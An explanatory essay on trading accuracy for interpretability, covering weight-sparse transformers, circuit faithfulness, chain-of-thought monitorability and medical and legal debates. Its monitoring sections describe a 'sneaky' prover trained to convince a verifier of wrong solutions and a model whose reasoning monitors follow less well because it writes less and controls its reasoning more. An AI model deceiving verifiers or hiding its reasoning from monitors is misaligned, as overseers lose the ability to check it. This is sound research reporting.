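To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the concept's value for that neuron and adds the products. If the text contains only a quotation mark, the total is 1 for "quotation mark" and −0.5 for the other two concepts, so a cut-off at zero classifies all three correctly. If a quotation mark and a bracket occur together, both of their totals fall to 0.5, which leaves less room for error. If all three concepts occur together, every total is 0 and the layer detects none of them. The scheme works because most concepts are absent from most pieces of text.

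Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, observed this kind of mixing in a small language model. They trained a model in which only a few neurons are active at a time, so that each neuron specialises, and then distilled one of its layers into an ordinary dense layer. Each neuron in the dense layer became a mixture of about 150 of the specialised neurons.

The layer in the example would be easy to read with one neuron per concept, but it would need three neurons. If the number of neurons is fixed, the layer can represent fewer concepts without superposition, so the approximation error rises. If the network can grow instead, it needs more computation.

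### Training with almost every weight at zero

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each position in the list is called a channel. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens, while MLP layers, which resemble the bank's small network, process each token separately. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron is connected to every channel.

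Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections, which should make it hard for a neuron to spread a concept over many channels. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in their sparsest models.

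The models learned from Python code. To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15. Their algorithm switches off parts of the model by fixing their activity at its average. It minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each part left on, similar to GOSDT's penalty for each leaf. The size of a circuit is its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts.

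A sparse model had circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. Freezing only the circuit for a task, while leaving the rest of the model intact, severely damaged performance on that task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 edges. It works like this:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
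2. In a later attention layer, the last token finds the opening mark by means of the first signal and copies the second signal from there.
3. A positive copy makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative copy makes a single one more likely.

A programmer can use these steps to work out what the model will do with a new string. This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its main components to the rest of the network, so those components may also contribute to other behaviours.

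A circuit for closing lists had a flaw. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checking whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. This implies that the model will close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues confirmed this on the complete model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

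These examples suggest that some circuits are readable, but they are weaker evidence that most are. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, is still only partly understood. They also point out that a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable. The number of edges is a structural proxy for interpretability, like the number of leaves in a tree.

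### The price in compute

Making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed raises its loss and shrinks its circuits, moving it along the Pareto frontier between loss and circuit size. Making the model wider improves that frontier. With the same number of nonzero weights, Gao and colleagues' larger models had both lower loss and smaller circuits.

However, Gao and colleagues estimate that these wider, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, a comparable sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

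A matrix with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 needs only a thousandth of the multiplications of a dense one, but modern processors get most of their speed from units that multiply large blocks of adjacent numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second with these units and about 60 trillion with its other units. When the nonzero weights are scattered across a matrix, the chip has to either multiply blocks that are mostly zeros or use its slower units.

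Training is also inefficient. A weight that is now zero may become useful later, so the algorithm computes an update for every weight before selecting which ones to keep. It also stores running averages for all of them. During training, many neurons stop activating for any input, which wastes part of the network.

Gao and colleagues think better software could considerably reduce the expense of training sparse models but never eliminate it. Even a chip designed for these models would need extra space to route each weight separately. They therefore consider it infeasible to train an interpretable model from scratch that matches the most capable dense models. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this expense a "terrible cost" and regards it as necessary to get very clean circuits.

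A developer with the budget for only one training run would get a much weaker model by making it sparse for interpretability. The sparse and dense models in the 16-fold comparison perform equally well by pretraining loss, but they did not have the same budget.

More money might not be enough either. Gao and colleagues couldn't scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists this as a difficulty.

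### Circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit is useful only if the complete model works the same way. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the other tasks.

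Drori then tested the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. No model had learned this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The search had created a new behaviour by choosing which parts of the model to switch off. The corresponding sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

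Another test used sentences with two names, in which the right pronoun refers to the first person named. The search used only sentences about one man and one woman, where a circuit can find the answer from the first name or use the second name and pick the opposite gender. Picking the opposite gender always fails when both people have the same gender. The complete model chose the right pronoun in such sentences with an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on that method. Yet many of the 77 successful searches returned a circuit that did.

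Drori switched parts off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori concedes that freezing might give more faithful circuits, but it also gave much larger ones, with about 100 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Still, the 16-fold difference comes from the same kind of search. The reverse test and manual checks make the string-closing circuit less likely to be an artefact, but Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

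### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task in advance. They set one nonzero weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short test describing those places, such as whether the current token is "import" or "from".

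To check a description, they ran the model on new text with the weight active only where the test was true. They counted the weight as interpretable if this undid at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and if activating the weight only where the test was false undid at most 25%. The test also had to be false at least half the time, because a description that fits everywhere would pass without explaining anything. The table gives the share of sampled weights that passed reliably on ten further pieces of text.

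| Model | Training text | Interpretable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | short stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | general text | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest, because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of interpretable weights about sixfold. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models were interpretable. One neuron that responds to numbers had nine nonzero input weights, each with its own description, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

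Even in the best model, most nonzero weights have no reliable description. Some may have roles that the tests can't express, because the tests use only nearby tokens and can't detect context such as being inside an unfinished string. A description also specifies only when a weight matters, so an engineer would still have to find out what the weight contributes in those cases.

### Cheaper routes to readable internals

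Korznikov and colleagues' model has dense weights but limits how many neurons are active. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, and for each token only the 8 most active neurons in each layer pass on a signal. To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new examples. These predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing.

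The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer to reach this loss, so readable neurons required layers eight times as wide. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and summarised their losses with a formula:

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide offsets this. That is far better than a hundredfold increase in compute, but the result comes from tiny models trained on simple children's stories. The connections between neurons also remain dense. Korznikov and colleagues still found small circuits, with a median of 12 neurons, but each one explains the model's answer to a single prompt, whereas a circuit in Gao and colleagues' work has to cover a whole task.

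Another way to save compute is to start from an existing dense model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, A and B, so that each intermediate unit reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and then adjusted the remaining weights.

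| Method | Nonzero weights | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse training from scratch | 26.77 million | 2,884 million | 3.45 |
| Decomposition | 26.77 million | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposition with adjustment | 26.77 million | 20.6 million | 3.44 |

Decomposition matched sparse training with less than 1% of the data. But both models keep about a third as many weights as the original matrices, far more than 1 in 1,000, and a unit with many connections is harder to follow. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, but they replaced only one of its matrices, so the rest of the model is no easier to interpret than before.

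Gao and colleagues tried to link sparse and dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and added "bridges", which translate the activity at each layer of one model into activity in the other. The training favoured translations that let either model take over partway through a computation and still reach the dense model's predictions. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble its signal for a single one. When they translated this change into the dense model, that model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second experiment, about colons at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models. The method still requires training a sparse model, but Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by training it only on a narrow range of important behaviours.

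Some of this effort may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders. They use these neurons to trace circuits without any sparse training. If these circuits prove readable and faithful, dense models already provide part of the interpretability that sparse training is meant to add.

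### Solutions that people can check

Reading a model's written reasoning requires no special architecture. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning, rewarding the model for a correct final answer. This reward does not depend on whether a person can follow the steps.

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only for correctness on grade-school mathematics problems made its answers more accurate but its solutions harder to check. OpenAI reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging the heavily trained model's solutions as they did judging those of a less trained one.

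Kirchner's group tried to prevent this with a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learns to judge whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and with wrong ones when its role is "sneaky". The verifier then learns from both kinds of solution, and the game repeats. The verifier's small size matters because a hurried person is more likely to be able to check a solution if a weak model can.

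Over the rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had judged them during training. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a difference the researchers called a legibility tax. The experiment is old for this field and used easy problems with known answers, so the size of the tax may be quite different for current models.

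### The monitorability tax

A mathematics teacher can check a written solution without knowing how its author thought of it, because the answer is right if every step is valid. But when someone reads a model's reasoning to find out why it made a decision, the text must also reflect what led to that decision.

A language model's chain of reasoning may be easy to read and still, like a post hoc explanation, describe the computation poorly. The network computes each token of the reasoning from billions of weights, and the final answer can depend on information that isn't in the text. A concept bottleneck model has the same problem when information also reaches its output through an unnamed channel alongside the named concepts.

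In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measure how well a monitor, usually another language model, can infer properties of a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. In one kind of test, the researchers change the prompt so that the model's answer changes, and the monitor has to detect the influence of that change. In another, the monitor has to identify which method the model used to solve a problem. Good results show that the reasoning is informative about behaviour, but it may still be an incomplete record of the computation.

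In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), the same group released much of the test material and code for its measure, g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor detects by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 90% and clears 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that always raises an alarm scores zero.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors that read a model's reasoning can be far more effective than those that see only its actions and outputs. Keeping that reasoning informative may require developers to use more compute or accept less capability, a tradeoff called the monitorability tax.

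Part of the cost of interpretability comes from using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore improve monitoring without losing capability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. If the large model writes 500 tokens per problem and the small one writes 4,000 at a quarter of the cost per token, the small model costs twice as much per problem for the same accuracy.

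Developers may also have to forgo some training to keep a model's reasoning informative. Rewarding a model directly for reasoning that looks acceptable can at first improve both its abilities and its behaviour, but with too much of this training, the reasoning becomes less informative while some of the unwanted behaviour remains. Developers who avoid this training lose the early improvement. Nobody has a general estimate of how large that loss is.

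Guan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in two of OpenAI's models, o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship in September 2026, is harder to monitor. According to the commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning is substantially less effective than monitoring that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", although it remains OpenAI's main approach. A company that needs reasoning it can follow could keep using Sol, but it would give up the work that only Astra can do.

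## When is it worth giving up accuracy for interpretability?

The bank's 12-question tree makes 12 errors per 100 new applicants, and its network makes 10. If nobody can find a more accurate tree of that size, the bank has to accept 200 extra errors per 10,000 applicants to have a model its loan officers can read. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the extra errors do and what the officers achieve by reading the tree.

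### The case for interpretable models

Rudin wants people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical treatment. She argues that a post hoc explanation is either redundant or sometimes wrong. This shows that an explanation can't fully replace an interpretable model, but it doesn't show how much accuracy to give up for one. Her arguments about how people use models matter more for that question.

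An interpretable model can help people account for information it doesn't use. The COMPAS score doesn't depend on how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge with a readable scorecard could see that it gives no points for seriousness.

An interpretable model that uses fewer inputs is also less exposed to typing errors. If clerks enter 1% of the answers wrongly, a COMPAS form with 130 entries has about a 27% chance (0.99¹³⁰) of being free of mistakes, compared with 97% for a form with three entries. Accuracy measured on clean test data does not reflect this difference.

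Both examples are weaker arguments against complex models than they look. Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if its makers published it, so publishing it would solve the judge's problem. The typing errors come from the number of inputs, and a readable additive model with 130 inputs would lead to just as many.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and more expert time, but thinks a flawed model is worse than the extra work when the stakes are high. She writes that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a fully black-box model, though she allows that one might exist. Her examples come from health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data is tabular.

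### The case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put tested accuracy before interpretability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because a theory of cancer implied that this would stop the disease returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Doctors can't fully explain their own judgements either. London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice", because it will leave some patients undiagnosed.

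He wants regulators to approve each system only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions, after trials that compare it with standard care.

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor believes and acts on it. People often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing the algorithm make a small mistake, even when following the advice would give better results. They do this more when the algorithm seems opaque.

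Suppose doctors are right about 80% of patients on their own, 88% with a readable model and 90% with a black box. If they use the readable model for everyone but are willing to use the black box for only half their patients, they are right about 88% of patients with the readable model and 85% with the black box. The black box is better only if they use it for more than 80% of patients. Hatherley and colleagues point out that designers have to account for this reluctance even if it is mere prejudice.

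Some users also need less accuracy than London assumes. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted the most accurate system possible, while others only wanted a system to point out suspicious areas that they would examine anyway.

The drug comparison supports Hatherley's side on one point, because drug trials measure what happens to patients, while a test set measures only whether a model's answers match the recorded ones. But London also asks for trials that measure outcomes, and these would capture the effects of doctors' reluctance too. So the two sides largely agree on the right test and disagree about what to prefer before anyone has run it. Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could bring large benefits to medicine, and object only to always putting accuracy first.

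Post hoc explanations might offer a compromise. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves and improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explainability.

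### Faults that people found by reading

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but Caruana (2017) recounts in *Transparent ML* that his team judged them unsafe for patients and chose logistic regression.

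The reason was a rule that another, readable method had learned from the data: patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals regarded asthmatics with pneumonia as being in great danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them that treatment.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to pneumonia with more modern interpretable models. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a GAM showed that the data contained the same kind of misleading pattern for patients with chest pain or heart disease. The researchers believe the old network had learned these patterns too. They missed the patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning method produced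 no rules about either condition. An interpretable model can therefore also give false reassurance about a black box trained on the same data.

This case affects how one should measure the trade-off. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that predicting a low risk for asthmatics improves a model's accuracy on the test set. An expert who edits the asthma curve to make the model safer may therefore reduce its measured accuracy. Part of a black box's advantage in measured accuracy could come from patterns that would harm patients.

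London replies that the prediction isn't wrong, since asthmatics who receive standard care do have a lower risk, but that using the score to decide who needs that care is a mistake. Caruana partly agrees: the model suits health insurers as it is but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. A hospital could discover this misuse through a trial, but possibly only after asthmatics had died at home, whereas a doctor who reads the curve can object beforehand.

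Interpretability may also require little loss of accuracy. According to AAAS, the new GAMs appear to be as accurate as neural networks on health-care problems. The team gave up accuracy for safety in the 1990s, but a hospital might not have to do so now.

Rudin's manhole project in New York suggests that interpretability can even increase accuracy, since engineers' comments on readable models helped to correct the data. The data included typed trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The significant improvements came from correcting the records and discovering false assumptions about how they were created. The team's most accurate models were sparse and used inputs developed during the project.

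But the project had no comparison group, and a black box trained on the corrected data might have done just as well. The bank could similarly use a readable model to find errors in its records and then let a network make the decisions. That would keep some of the benefit of a readable model without any loss of accuracy, but nobody could check whether the network had learned a new misleading pattern.

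### Reading a model while using it

In both cases, experts had time to study a model before anyone relied on it. Marton and colleagues found the wall-following agent in DistShift this way too. There is much less evidence that readable models help people who have to decide one case after another.

In the apartment-price experiments, which tested this fairly directly, seeing a short model's weights sometimes made people worse at correcting an absurd price. A loan officer who uses the same tree every day might do better, but a bank shouldn't assume that its officers will catch errors just because they can read the tree.

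### A break-even calculation

The bank can work out how many errors its officers would have to catch, assuming for now that all errors are equally costly and that officers can correct errors only when they can read the model.

| | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Errors in 10,000 cases | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Errors after officers correct c of them | 1,000 | 1,200 − c |

The tree breaks even at c = 200, when officers correct one in six of its errors. The same two-point gap can require much more or much less of them, depending on how accurate the models are:

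| Accuracy of black box and readable model | Readable model's errors | Share that reviewers must correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% and 97% | 300 | 67% |
| 90% and 88% | 1,200 | 17% |
| 70% and 68% | 3,200 | 6% |

Reviewers can't correct errors that nobody could have foreseen, so noisy problems are harder than the last row makes them look. In the bank's case, 7 errors per 100 were unavoidable, which leaves only 500 of the tree's 1,200 errors to correct. The officers would have to find 200 of those 500, or 40%.

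They will also overrule some correct predictions. If they wrongly reverse 1% of the tree's 8,800 correct answers, they add 88 errors and have to catch 288 to break even, which is more than half of the avoidable errors. If they could also catch 50 of the network's errors without reading the network, for example by noticing a mistyped income, they would have to catch 338 of the tree's errors to break even.

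Other assumptions favour the tree. If the errors that officers catch are four times as harmful as the average error, catching 50 of them makes up for the 200 extra errors. A single repair can also remove many errors. If one fault in the tree causes the wrong answer for 2% of applicants, finding and repairing it before the tree goes into use removes 200 errors. The pneumonia case was of this kind, except that the harmful predictions counted as correct in the test data.

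A two-point loss in accuracy is easiest to justify when experts can study the model in advance and the data probably contain systematic faults, and hardest when the only benefit is that a busy person can look at the model before approving each decision.

### What people prefer

Experts and the public don't always choose the same side of the trade-off. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, organised two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, who spent five days listening to expert witnesses and discussing the question. They then voted on which of three systems to use in four situations:

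| System | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two medical situations, most jurors thought an accurate answer mattered more than knowing the reasons for it. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you won. In the other situations, jurors gave more weight to letting people learn from a decision and to finding bias in the system.

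The researchers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match real systems. This matters most for criminal justice, where jurors were most willing to give up accuracy. On the Broward County data, a short rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, so jurors might not have to give up any accuracy.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in total. In one, 170 Americans rated how important it was for an AI system to be explainable in each of 20 uses, even if it was accurate. The median rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons also rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were higher or the system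 allocated something scarce.

But when people had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, high stakes and scarcity made them favour accuracy. People may want more of both when a decision matters more, so a survey about interpretability alone can't show how much accuracy they would give up for it. The jurors' votes on criminal justice don't fit this pattern, perhaps because the jurors had days to think about bias and appeals. Nussberger and colleagues warn that this preference for accuracy could encourage the spread of systems that make important ethical decisions nobody can easily explain.

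Professionals who had to work with the predictions chose differently. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) asked 40 cost experts at a German car maker to pick a model for estimating how a design change would affect a car's costs. Each expert chose a model for 16 versions of the task, which gave 640 choices.

| Model | Error on company data | Explainability rating, out of 7 | Share of choices |
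|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar past cars | 13.8 | 6.7 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 11.0 | 6.1 | 47% |
| Boosted model | 8.8 | 2.7 | 26% |

Linear regression's error was 25% higher than the boosted model's, but the experts, who knew these error figures, still chose one of the two readable models almost three times out of four. Hammann and Wouters suggest that people want to question a model more when a task is uncertain. They asked the experts to rate the importance of explainability relative to accuracy on a ten-point scale. The rating was about 0.9 points higher when estimated costs were far above target rather than slightly above it, and about 0.9 points higher early in a car's development than late. An unpredictable project raised it by about 0.4 points. The effect of estimating a whole car rather than one part was smaller and only marginally significant, and having data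 on an earlier model of the car made no significant difference.

Unlike a patient waiting for a kidney, these experts have to defend their estimates to colleagues, so a model they can't explain is less useful to them. But their choices in the study had no consequences, and most of the experts knew little about machine learning. They might have accepted the boosted model after working with it for a year, or after missing a cost target because of a poor estimate.

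### What the law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that are made with high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require the model itself to be interpretable. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

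The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is separate from those duties but depends on which systems count as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before 2 December 2027.

The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, is less clear. Van der Veer and colleagues explain that it mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage, because lawmakers removed the right from the binding articles. Rudin adds that such rules don't specify whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. A French law on decisions by public bodies goes further by letting citizens find out, on request, which parameters an algorithm used and, where appropriate,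 how it weighted them in their case.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The lender has to name the principal reasons, usually no more than four, such as card balances that are too high compared with the applicant's credit limits. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. A bank can read the reasons directly from a scorecard. It may also use a black-box model if it can supply the reasons, but they must be the actual reasons for the refusal, so a post hoc explanation that names the wrong inputs could put the bank in breach.

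Rudin has proposed two stricter rules. The first would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would never require anyone to give up accuracy, though she accepts that applying it too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. The second would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital or bank would then know how large the accuracy gap is before deciding whether its reviewers could make up for it.
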